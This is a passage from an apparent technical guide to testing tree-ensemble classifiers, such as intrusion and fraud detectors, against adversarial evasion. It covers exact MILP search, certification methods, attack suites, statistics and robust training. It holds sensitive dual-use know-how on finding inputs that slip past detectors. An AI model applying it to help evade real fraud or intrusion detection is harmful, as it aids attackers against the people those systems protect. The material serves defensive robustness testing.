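b ≥ 0.10·p₃ + 0.10·p₂ + 0.40·p₁

b ≥ 0.10·p₅ + 0.10·p₄

The first line measures how far x1 has to fall from 0.60. It takes 0.10 to reach the threshold at 0.50, another 0.10 to reach 0.40 and another 0.40 to reach 0. Trees 1 and 3 can't both vote "benign", because x1 can't be above 0.40 and at most 0 at once. That leaves trees 1 and 2, with b = 0.10, or trees 2 and 3, with b = 0.60. The solver finds an evading change of size 0.10 and proves that no smaller change works. It would return the same distance for the changed forest, since it doesn't rely on a change to one feature improving the score by itself.

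Most solvers find the minimum by branch and bound. They first let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a value no higher than the true minimum. Suppose the voting constraint required at least 1.5 votes, which is equivalent to 2 when votes are whole. Setting p₃, l₂, p₅ and l₅ to 0.75 then satisfies every constraint with b = 0.075, although no input corresponds to these fractional values. The solver next tries p₃ = 0 and p₃ = 1 separately. With p₃ = 0, only tree 2 can vote "benign", so no solution exists. With p₃ = 1, b is at least 0.10, and (0.50, 0.30) achieves it. For a large ensemble, the solver may go through millions of branches.

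The program can also include constraints on the input. Kantchelian and colleagues give the constraint for one-hot categories. Requiring x1 and x2 to be shares that add up to 1 takes one more equation and variables for the two values. With this requirement, the program for the example forest has no solution.

### How hard the search can get

Kantchelian and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They show that an efficient method for it would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each true if at least one of its three conditions holds. The task is to find variable values that make every clause true.

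Each clause becomes a small tree that tests its three variables. The leaf where the clause is false outputs minus the number of clauses, and all the other leaves output 1, so a single false clause makes the total score negative. Finding any input with a positive score means solving the formula, so the problem is hard even without requiring the nearest such input. The proof uses specially built ensembles, and the problem may be far easier for trained ones.

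The experiments measured minimal evasion distances for 100 test images, using models trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The tree models were a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees with 4 levels and a random forest of 80 trees with up to 22 levels. Gurobi found exact distances for both, and the tree ensembles were brittle under all four distance measures. The comparison with the neural network is less certain because its distances came from gradient descent and similar searches, which give only upper bounds, so the network may have been more brittle than it looked. The comparison with the linear models and a piecewise-linear classifier is sound because Gurobi solved those exactly too.

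A third tree model had 1,000 trees with 6 levels each, and its training included evading inputs. The solver had not finished on this model after a day on a six-core machine. Kantchelian and colleagues then gave the solver an evading input from their faster attack, stopped it after an hour and reported the smallest distance found. Those distances are also upper bounds.

### Proving robustness without finding the minimum

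A tester often doesn't need the exact distance, because certifying an input at budget ε only requires showing that the highest score for the wrong label anywhere in the box stays below the cut-off. Chen and colleagues compute an upper limit on that score by discarding every leaf that no input in the box can reach, then adding up the most harmful remaining leaf value from each tree. If this total is below the cut-off, no input in the box can evade the forest.

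The simple total can be too pessimistic. Suppose tree 2 of the example forest tested x1 instead of x2, and voted "benign" when x1 was above 0.70 and at most 0.80. At ε = 0.15, x1 can range from 0.45 to 0.75, so tree 1 can vote "benign" near the bottom of the interval and tree 2 near the top. The simple total counts both votes, so it can't certify the input. But no value of x1 makes both trees vote "benign", so the true maximum is one vote and the input is safe.

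Chen and colleagues correct this by merging trees. They list every pair of leaves from trees 1 and 2 whose boxes overlap and treat each overlap as a leaf of a single larger tree. None of these pairs has two "benign" votes, so the new total is 1 and the proof succeeds. The method merges trees in small groups, then merges the groups. The limit gets tighter at every level and is exact once all the trees are merged.

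In graph terms, each leaf is a node, and an edge joins two leaves whose boxes overlap. If the boxes have parallel sides and every two in a group overlap, then all of them share a common region. A single input can therefore reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, exactly when the leaves form a clique, meaning that every two are joined by an edge. This also shows that exact search takes polynomial time if the number of features is small and fixed, but with forty features the polynomial is far too large to help.

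Repeating the test at ten budgets, chosen by repeated halving, gives a distance within which the input is provably safe. The table compares its average on standard boosted models with the true minimum and with the OPT attack of Cheng and colleagues:

| Data | Provably safe distance | True minimum | Distance found by OPT | Time for proof | Time for exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
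| Digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 5.1 s | 367 s |
| Covertype | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 3.4 s | 355 s |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.4 s | 47 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.3 s | 68 min |

The distances proved safe were 66% to 100% of the true minimum on the nine data sets. On web spam the attack needed changes about 35 times as large as necessary, so a test based on the attack alone would have greatly overstated the model's robustness. Letting the whole-number variables take fractions also gives a safe distance, but on the digits that distance was only 0.003, and computing it took almost as long as the exact search.

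The sides of the box can have different lengths. The tester can set the width to zero for any feature the attacker can't change, and can give other features different limits in each direction. The method as published does not handle relations between features, so it may count impossible inputs as threats, but its certificates remain valid.

### Veritas

Merging goes in large steps, and each step is much more expensive than the last. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced a finer search called Veritas. It chooses leaves one tree at a time and rates each partial choice by

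value of the leaves chosen so far + highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree

A leaf is compatible if its box overlaps all the boxes chosen so far. The second part of the rating is never too low, so the best rating on the list is always an upper limit on the score. Veritas extends the choice with the best rating, and the limit falls as the search proceeds.

In the example with conflicting trees, the rating starts at two "benign" votes. If Veritas picks tree 1's "benign" leaf, tree 2 has only "attack" leaves left, so the rating falls to 1. If it picks tree 1's "attack" leaf, only tree 2 can still vote "benign". The rating is 1 either way, so the search certifies the input after looking at one tree.

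To find evading inputs early, Veritas can multiply the second part of the rating by a factor below 1. This moves nearly complete choices up the list, and each complete choice corresponds to a real input with a known score. At any moment the tester therefore has a score that some input reaches and a limit that no input exceeds. The input being tested is evadable if that score is past the cut-off, certified if the limit falls short of it, and undecided otherwise.

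Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging method on boosted digit classifiers with 50 five-level trees per digit, allowing ten seconds per calculation. Veritas gave a tighter limit on the score in all 12,600 calculations, and in 59% of them it matched the merging method's best limit more than 1,000 times as fast. But the two methods ended with the same certified distance in 84.5% of the 1,260 searches. Veritas also proved its distance optimal in 99% of the searches, which merging can do only when it runs to completion.

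The experiments also included harder problems, in which many or all features could vary widely. For ensembles of 25 to 500 trees, Veritas found exact solutions to three to five times as many of these problems within 30 seconds as merging did. The gap remaining between its two bounds was wider for ensembles with more or deeper trees. Certifying a single input is usually easier because the small box around it rules out most of the leaves.

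### What a certificate or a timeout means

A certificate proves that one model gives the same label to every input in one box. It doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't cover a retrained version of the model, a different alarm cut-off or an attacker who can leave the box.

An evading input found by exact search doesn't always reveal a fault in the model. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used the tool of Chen and colleagues to search around each of 2,200 test points of a boosted classifier, and found 258 violations of robustness. In 35 cases, training examples of both classes lay within the same small neighbourhood, so a change of label was expected there. In 137 cases, the neighbourhood contained training examples of only one class, which makes an error more likely. The other 86 had too few examples nearby to judge.

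Limited numerical precision can lead the tester to record a false evasion or miss a real one. Solvers accept small violations of their constraints, and an evading input often lies right next to a threshold, so Kantchelian and colleagues move features 0.0001 past the threshold. The tester should always run the solver's answer through the real model before recording an evasion.

If the solver runs out of time on an input, the result for that input is unknown. Suppose a forest classifies 950 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and exact search certifies 700 of them, finds adversarial examples for 200 and times out on 50. Robust accuracy is then between 70% and 75%. Counting the timeouts as robust would report the upper end as if it were proven. Leaving them out would assume that they are robust at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful because they were harder to solve. More time or a better attack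 can narrow the range. If the solver was minimising the distance to an adversarial example, it also has a lower bound on that distance when it stops, which may be enough to certify the input at a smaller budget.

The number of trees that exact search can handle depends on their depth, the number of features, the size of the box and the training method. The two HIGGS models in the leaf-tuple study both had 300 trees of up to 8 levels, but exact search averaged 21 seconds per input on the random forest and 52 minutes on the boosted trees. Forests with fully grown trees have many more leaves than either of these models.

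Chandra and colleagues provide more recent evidence from a related NP-complete problem, the search for glitches, where a small increase in one feature makes the output jump and then jump back. Their mixed-integer program handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees with 8 levels within about an hour and a half. This result doesn't carry over directly, because they search the whole input space rather than the surroundings of one input. But they found glitches in almost every published model they examined, so narrow strips like those in the example forest, which a single large FGSM step can jump over, are common in practice.

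### From transferred FGSM to exact search on one detector

Zaro applied nearly the whole range of methods to two tree ensembles, a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees with 8 levels. Both models separate benign traffic from six families of attack in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used intrusion-detection data set. Zaro repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The adversarial attacks could change only the features Zaro listed as changeable, and the gradients for FGSM and PGD came from a separately trained neural network.

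Zaro's threshold search tries values just below and just above each threshold inside the box, up to 24 thresholds per feature, as well as both ends of the interval. It goes through all the features three times. The exact search uses the program of Kantchelian and colleagues, with extra constraints that keep whole-number features whole and each minimum, mean and maximum in order. The table gives the percentage of malicious flows that the models still detected:

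| Test | Forest, ε = 0.2 | XGBoost, ε = 0.2 | Forest, ε = 0.5 | XGBoost, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Transferred FGSM | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Transferred PGD | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SimBA | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Threshold search | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Exact search, at least | 99.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Exact search, at most | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

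The "at least" row counts only certified flows, while the "at most" row also includes flows the solver left undecided. There were 49 undecided flows and 55 confirmed evasions in about 20,000 searches, assuming every family supplied its full quota of flows. Some flows were undecided because the solver reached its time limit, and others because the evasion it proposed failed on the real model.

Transferred FGSM gave nearly the right answer for both ensembles, but nobody could have known that from the FGSM result alone. At ε = 0.2, the convolutional network's detection rate was 99.7% under transferred FGSM but 90.9% under SimBA. At ε = 0.5, the transformer detected 97.3% of flows under transferred FGSM but only 66.7% under SimBA. Both robust and fragile models can therefore score high under the weak attack. The threshold search made it more plausible that the trees were robust, but it changes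 one feature at a time and could have stalled as it does on the changed example forest, a possibility that only the exact search ruled out.

The table also contains an inconsistency. XGBoost detected 99.7% of flows under the threshold search at ε = 0.2, but the exact search certified 100.0%. No attack can push detection below a certified minimum if both methods use the same flows and the same box. Rounding may be the cause, because the other attacks round whole-number features after each change and can leave the box, while the exact search keeps those features inside it. The samples may also have differed. The gap is a few tenths of a percentage point and doesn't affect the conclusion, but comparing each flow's result under the two methods would resolve the discrepancy.

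The exact search did not enforce the identities from Zaro's consistency audit, but this doesn't weaken its certificates.

Zaro's main finding concerns attacks that the models had never seen. For each family in turn, Zaro retrained the models without it and measured how many of its flows they detected at the same 1% rate of false alarms. The forest detected 76.2% on average and XGBoost 40.2%, although both had scored 99.7% in the worst robustness test at budgets up to 0.2. The averages conceal large differences between families:

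| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Brute force | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% |

The last two rows are based on only 221 and 32 test flows per seed. The results also depended on how the training data was sampled. The forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and less than 26% with the other three.

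These results are consistent with the certificates, because a certificate covers a box around a known attack flow, and a new kind of attack can lie far outside all such boxes. When Zaro repeated the comparison on a second data set, without the exact search, the forest detected 99.8% of altered flows from known families and 83.3% of flows from unseen ones. XGBoost detected 99.1% and 71.0%, respectively.

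## Building the test suite and judging a reported result

Transferred FGSM came close to the right answer on Zaro's forest, but Zaro needed an exact search to confirm that. A test suite should therefore combine fast attacks, which find most of the evading inputs, with slower methods that show how many the fast attacks missed.

Most published advice on testing comes from research on neural networks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give general principles and a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences, building a new attack for each. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that all thirteen appeared after the checklist, yet their robustness was still overstated. The paper proposes automatic checks for six common ways an attack can fail.

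### The tests in order

The tester first writes down the threat model and freezes the forest, including its cut-off. Every test then uses the same permitted changes:

1. Run the unaltered inputs through the complete attack code with ε = 0, and record the accuracy for each class.
2. Add random signs of size ε as a control.
3. Transfer FGSM and PGD from several different substitutes, such as a linear model, a small neural network and, if the trees are available, a smoothed copy of the forest.
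4. Run a score-based attack such as Square Attack, with extra random draws from inside the box.
5. Run a decision-based attack such as HopSkipJump, starting from several real inputs of the other class.
6. Run a threshold search or the leaf-tuple attack.
7. Take a random sample of the inputs that no attack has evaded, and run an exact search on each.

The cut-off matters because attack libraries usually call the model's default prediction function. Suppose a voting forest of 200 trees flags a payment when more than 20% of the trees vote "fraud". If all 200 vote "fraud", an attacker has to change 160 votes to avoid the flag. With two classes, scikit-learn's default picks the more probable one, so attack code that relies on it would record a success after about 100 votes had changed.

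High accuracy under random noise is very weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Random noise is included as a control, to show how much of an attack's effect comes from its direction.

The figures below are starting points for a table with about forty columns, not fixed standards.

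| Test | Access needed | Cost per input | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Labels | 1 prediction | Accuracy matches the deployed model's exactly |
| Random signs | Labels | 1 to 10 predictions per budget | The average over draws is steady |
| Transfer | Labels | About 100 predictions, plus training | A new substitute evades almost no new inputs |
| Score-based attack | Probabilities | 1,000 to 10,000 predictions | Doubling the queries evades almost no new inputs |
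| Decision-based attack | Labels | 5,000 to 20,000 predictions | Doubling the queries barely shortens the distances |
| Leaf-tuple attack | Model file | Often under a second | New starting points give no shorter distance |
| Exact search | Model file | Seconds to over an hour | The search has an answer or runs out of time |

A tester who can only query the model must stop after the decision-based attack, and the result remains an upper bound on robust accuracy. A tester who has the model file but little time should go straight from the clean run to the leaf-tuple attack and the exact search. The query attacks are then mainly useful for checking the code, because if HopSkipJump succeeds on an input that the exact search certifies as robust, one of the two contains a mistake.

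Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model implies robustness against one who doesn't, but not the reverse. They also advise against relying on a defence's design staying secret. For a forest, knowing the whole model means knowing the thresholds and leaf values. FGSM on a separately trained substitute uses neither, so it is wrong to call it a white-box test of the forest.

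Testing can end early if the attacks have already pushed accuracy below what the operator can accept. The forest has failed, and an exact search could only lower the figure further. If accuracy is still acceptable, the exact search shows how far to trust it. Sampling only from the inputs that survived every attack saves the slow search for cases where the answer is unknown. The estimate is then

robust accuracy ≈ share of all inputs that survive every attack × share of sampled survivors that the search certifies

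The tester should time the search on ten inputs before choosing the sample size. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* measured exact verification time for forests of 5 to 125 trees with 3 to 9 levels. The time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the number of trees and their depth. The study also found boosted trees about ten times as fast to verify as most forests, but Zhang and colleagues found that the boosted trees took far longer on HIGGS. The models differed in size and training, so a tester can't use either result to predict the time for a new model.

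In the same study, adding trees beyond a certain number had little effect on how large a change was needed to evade the forest, while greater depth often made smaller changes sufficient. Testing a forest with a tenth of the trees but the same depth took between a tenth and less than a thousandth of the time. A tester can use such a forest to choose sensible budgets before testing the full forest, but certificates for the smaller forest do not apply to the full one.

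### Combining the results

Suppose attack A evades the forest on three of ten inputs and attack B evades it on two, with one input in common. Accuracy is 70% under A and 80% under B. A real attacker can try both and keep whichever works. Together, the attacks evade the forest on four inputs, so the worst-case accuracy is 60%.

Taking the lowest accuracy over the attacks would give 70% here. Zaro summarised results this way, and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* recommends reporting the index under the strongest attack as the main result. Both summaries either match or overstate the robustness found by combining the attacks input by input. The gap is largest when the attacks succeed on different inputs, which is why it helps to run different kinds of attack.

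The simplest record is a table with one row per input and one column per attack. Each cell holds the smallest evading change that the attack found for that input, and the smallest value in each row is used to plot accuracy against ε. An evading input counts if and only if it satisfies the threat model, whichever attack produced it and even if the noise control found it by luck.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 300 inputs tried, its true success rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of 300 failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, if an attack fails on all n inputs, its true success rate could be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. For the 120 inputs on which Rajhans and Khawarey ran HopSkipJump, that would be 2.5%. This limit accounts only for chance in drawing the inputs, not for evading changes that the attack missed.

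Comparing two forests takes fewer inputs if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose that, of 300 inputs, 18 evade only forest A and 6 evade only forest B. Forest B's accuracy is then 4 percentage points higher, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points. If the forests had been tested on separate samples of 300 and accuracy were near 50%, the standard error would have been 4.1 points, too large to tell the forests apart.

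### Reading someone else's result

A low accuracy figure needs different checks from a high one. If the forest misclassifies an altered input that an attacker could submit, the attacker can evade it with that input, however crude the attack. The reader of a low figure should therefore look for coding errors, wrong scaling and impossible inputs. With a high figure, the main question is whether a stronger attack would have found more misclassified inputs.

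The reader should also judge the claim against its own threat model. Carlini and colleagues point out that an evading input outside the claimed norm and budget does not refute a claim of robustness within them, though it may still show that the claim is of little practical use. A claim without a stated norm and budget is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

Several patterns in published figures point to specific mistakes:

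| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at its clean value for every ε | The attack moved no inputs | Count the altered inputs that differ from the originals |
| Accuracy drops at the smallest ε and then stays near one class's share | The forest gives almost every altered input the same label, or the scaling is wrong | Print the confusion matrix and rerun with ε = 0 |
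| Accuracy rises with ε | The attack steps over evading regions | Carry successes at smaller budgets forward |
| PGD does less harm than FGSM | The steps are too few or too short, or the code discards earlier successes | Measure how far features moved, double the steps and keep the best point |
| Noise does as much harm as the attack | Very close thresholds, an ID or timestamp among the features, or a coding error | Hold suspect features fixed and rerun with ε = 0 |
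| A query attack beats a gradient attack | The gradient is missing or comes from a poor substitute | Use the trees' own thresholds |
| Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy | The attack corrected some wrong answers | Attack only correctly classified inputs |
| An attack beats a certified minimum | The two methods allow different changes | Compare them input by input |

Raj and colleagues' forest, for example, shows the second and third of these patterns.

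Pintor and colleagues automate checks of this kind and run them in a fixed order. Before the attack, the code checks a small random subset of inputs for missing gradients and an unstable loss. After the attack, it checks for successful adversarial inputs that the attack discarded, unfinished optimisation, and attacks that fool the substitute but not the target. If none of these checks explains a failed attack, the tester removes the limit on ε. Some input of another class must then exist, so an attack that still fails is stuck.

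Some of these checks need changes for trees. The missing-gradient check flags almost every input to a forest, whether the forest is robust or brittle. The recommended fix is BPDA, the backward-pass approximation, using the identity in place of the problematic layer. The identity doesn't suit a tree, because a tree's leaf values don't resemble its inputs, so the tester needs a smoothed copy of the forest or a substitute model.

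The instability check draws 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 of the starting point and measures the relative change in loss, with an alarm threshold of 10%. Most of these points cross no split threshold, so the loss doesn't change. If every tree votes for the correct class, the starting cross-entropy loss is zero and the formula divides by zero.

The check for discarded successes also applies to transfer tests on forests. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, returned the last point on the path even when an earlier point had succeeded. AutoAttack returned the original input if it found no adversarial example for the model it attacked. In a transfer test, the forest would then receive an unaltered input and classify it correctly. Library code may have changed since, but a tester should still submit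 the intermediate points to the forest rather than rely on the returned one.

Their convergence check tracks the lowest loss so far and flags an attack as unfinished if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. On a forest, the score improves in jumps, often with long flat stretches between them, so the check can easily miss an unfinished attack if the last ten steps fall in a flat stretch. Doubling the number of queries is a safer check. For the test with unlimited ε, the tester should let all features vary, even if the threat model fixes some of them. In the example forest, fixing x2 at 0.40 makes evasion impossible at any budget, so failure would be the correct result.

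Passing all six checks doesn't prove robustness, as Pintor and colleagues themselves say, because a different attack may still succeed. Carlini and colleagues say worst-case robustness is usually too hard to compute exactly. For tree ensembles of moderate size, though, an exact search can often compute it, so a reader can reasonably ask for more than a list of failed attacks.

### Forests trained to resist attacks

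In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen and colleagues change how training chooses each split. Ordinary training picks the feature j and threshold t with the highest score S, a measure of how well the split separates the classes. Robust splitting assumes that an attacker may first move every training example by up to ε:

choose j and t to maximise the minimum of S(j, t, I′) over all permitted I′

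Here I′ is the set of training examples at the node after the attacker has moved them. In one example with ten points, the best ordinary split has 80% accuracy, but every point lies so close to the threshold that an attacker can reduce the accuracy to zero. Another split has only 70% accuracy, but its accuracy stays at 70% under attack.

Only examples within ε of the threshold can change sides. If there are m of them, they can be arranged in 2ᵐ ways, too many to check at every candidate split. The version for boosted trees therefore computes the score for four arrangements and uses the lowest: none of these examples move, all go left, all go right, or those on the two sides swap places.

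Chen and colleagues measured the models with exact search where that was feasible. The distances are averages over correctly classified inputs.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Minimal distance, ordinary | Minimal distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| CodRNA | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
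| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The CodRNA row shows a weakness of average distances. The robust model gets more inputs wrong, and those inputs drop out of its average. If those were mostly borderline cases with short distances, dropping them would raise the average without making the remaining inputs any safer. Robust accuracy over all inputs avoids this problem.

The same experiments show how an inexact attack can distort the comparison. On the two digits, the attack of Cheng and colleagues found average distances of 0.168 for the ordinary model and 0.406 for the robust one, an improvement by a factor of 2.4. The true factor was 4.9, because the attack overestimated the ordinary model's distance by a factor of 2.6 and the robust model's by 1.3. On another pair of models, the error could exaggerate the improvement instead.

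*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared several newer methods using exact verification. Its fraud data set produced the largest differences. The perturbation budget was only 0.00015:

| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% |
| Forest with robust splitting | 76% | 73% |
| Groot forest | 77% | 76% |
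| Boosted trees with robust splitting | 74% | 41% |
| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% |

Groot finds the best robust split at each node quickly and exactly, while Robust Boost changes the boosting loss. Training a Groot forest on these data took 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary forest and 47 minutes for Robust Boost.

The budgets in this study were meant to let attacks succeed against an ordinary forest on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly. On the fraud data, attacks succeeded on 87% of those inputs for the ordinary forest in the final comparison. This gap, which the study doesn't explain, suggests that a budget chosen on one trained forest may be far too harsh or too lenient for another.

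A model that always predicts the majority class passes every robustness test, because no change to the input alters its output. Its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, as Robust Boost's does here. The study suggests that some of its models, particularly the ordinary boosted trees on the fraud data, may have gained robustness by predicting the majority class more often. To rule this out, a report must give the class shares and the accuracy for each class before and after the attack.

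A fair comparison also needs a baseline of ordinary forests whose settings have been tuned for robustness. On three of the study's six data sets, these came close to the specially trained forests. Adding random noise to the training data could reduce robustness. On German Credit, it lowered the forest's robust accuracy from 70% to 50%, even though it raised clean accuracy from 73% to 78%.

### Attacks the defence has not seen

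Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attacks used in training, according to the summary of their checklist in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018). For example, Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on evading inputs from an attack that changes as few features as possible. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting model was harder to evade when measured by number of features changed, but easier to evade under the other three norms, including L∞. Repeating only the training attack would have made the hardening look successful.

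Chen and colleagues suggest a reason specific to boosting. Each round added inputs that evaded the current model, so only later trees were trained on them. The first trees stayed in the ensemble unchanged and may have remained its weak point.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack to generate altered inputs at ε = 0.30, added them to the training data in a ratio of one to four, and retrained the tree ensembles. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The random forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

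Rajhans and Khawarey think that ε = 0.30 was too large for a forest that was already moderately robust. Part of the fall could also be chance. In their main table, the same untreated forest has an index of 0.793, so two runs of the attack differed by 0.024, about half the size of the fall. They don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs for this comparison.

On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index under Square Attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340. Under ZOO it rose by only 0.006, and under HopSkipJump it did not change. The forest may have learned to resist only Square Attack, but the other two attacks were too weak to show whether it had. The forest's index under each was already above 0.8, so they failed on most of the inputs for which Square Attack could evade the forest. XGBoost improved under all three attacks, by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump,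 which the paper presents as genuine hardening.

An independent attack therefore has to be strong as well as different. The leaf-tuple attack would be a good choice. If the training attack tried only corners of the box, as the original Square Attack does, the retrained forest could still mislabel inputs in narrow strips between the corners, and an exact search would find those strips.

Some defences change the prediction rule rather than the training. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues describe an earlier design that returns "uncertain" when the members of an ensemble disagree too much. Suppose a forest does this whenever between 30% and 70% of its trees vote "attack". A standard attack stops just below 50%, so the forest answers "uncertain". The tester has to continue the attack until the share falls below 30%.

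Their own defence trains classifiers on different subsets of the features and uses about a third of the classifiers, picked at random, for each prediction. A query attack evaded the baseline, a support vector machine, on 100% of attempts and the new ensemble on 32.49%. The test used 600 synthetic inputs with ten features and only this attack, whose search method was designed for classifiers in which one class fills a convex region. An ensemble over feature subsets need not produce such a region, so the attack may have succeeded less often because it suits the ensemble less well.

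Randomness can also make an attack fail without making the model robust, and Pintor and colleagues recommend attacking an average over the random choices. If the model picks three of its ten classifiers, a tester with the file can do better, because there are only 120 possible committees and the tester can compute how many of them misclassify each altered input. Randomness probably mattered little in this case, since turning it off raised the attack's success rate only to 35.63%.

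### What benchmarks leave out

No standard benchmark covers this whole suite. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on four models and eleven tabular data sets. It measures whether an attack works and how noticeable the change is, for example by counting the altered features and checking whether the values are unusual for the data. But its attacks are gradient methods such as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which can't run directly on a tree ensemble. He and colleagues focus on white-box attacks because they consider them the worst case, and for a forest that reasoning would favour attacks that use the trees' structure.

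Djilani and colleagues attacked tree ensembles while enforcing relations between features. On the credit data, their direct search missed evasions that a transferred attack found, and neither method can certify that an input is robust.

According to NIST, its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides shared terms, a taxonomy of attacks, and a discussion of possible defences and the limits of some of them. The OECD, which catalogues AI policy documents, says the document includes this discussion for each category of attack. A tester can use the taxonomy to describe the attacker in terms others will recognise, but still has to choose the budgets, query limits and sample sizes.

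### A short model report

The forest in this example is invented. It has 100 trees of up to 8 levels and flags fraudulent card payments.

In this threat model, a fraudster wants the forest to pass a fraudulent payment as genuine. The fraudster can change the amount, the time of day and the number of items, each by up to a fraction ε of its range in the training data. Counts must stay whole numbers, and the code recomputes the price per item after every change. The test uses the forest's current cut-off, which flags 1% of genuine payments as fraud.

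The test data are 1,000 fraudulent payments made after the training period. The forest flags 900 of them. Running the attack code with ε = 0 gives the same 900.

| Test at ε = 0.05 | Payments evaded, of 900 |
|---|---|
| Random signs, one draw | 12 |
| FGSM and PGD from four substitutes | 58 |
| Square Attack with draws inside the box | 149 |
| HopSkipJump, ten starting points | 112 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 187 |
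| All attacks combined | 210 |

After all attacks, the forest still flags 690 payments, or 69%. Doubling the queries evaded two more payments, which the total includes.

An exact search on 300 of the 690, chosen at random, took about three hours. It certified 279, found evading changes for 15 and ran out of time on 6. The estimated robust detection rate is therefore between 64.2% and 65.6%, or roughly 62% to 67% allowing for sampling error.

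The bank requires at least 60% detection, so the forest passes at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.10, the attacks alone reduced detection to 41%, so the forest fails. The testers did not run the exact search at that budget.
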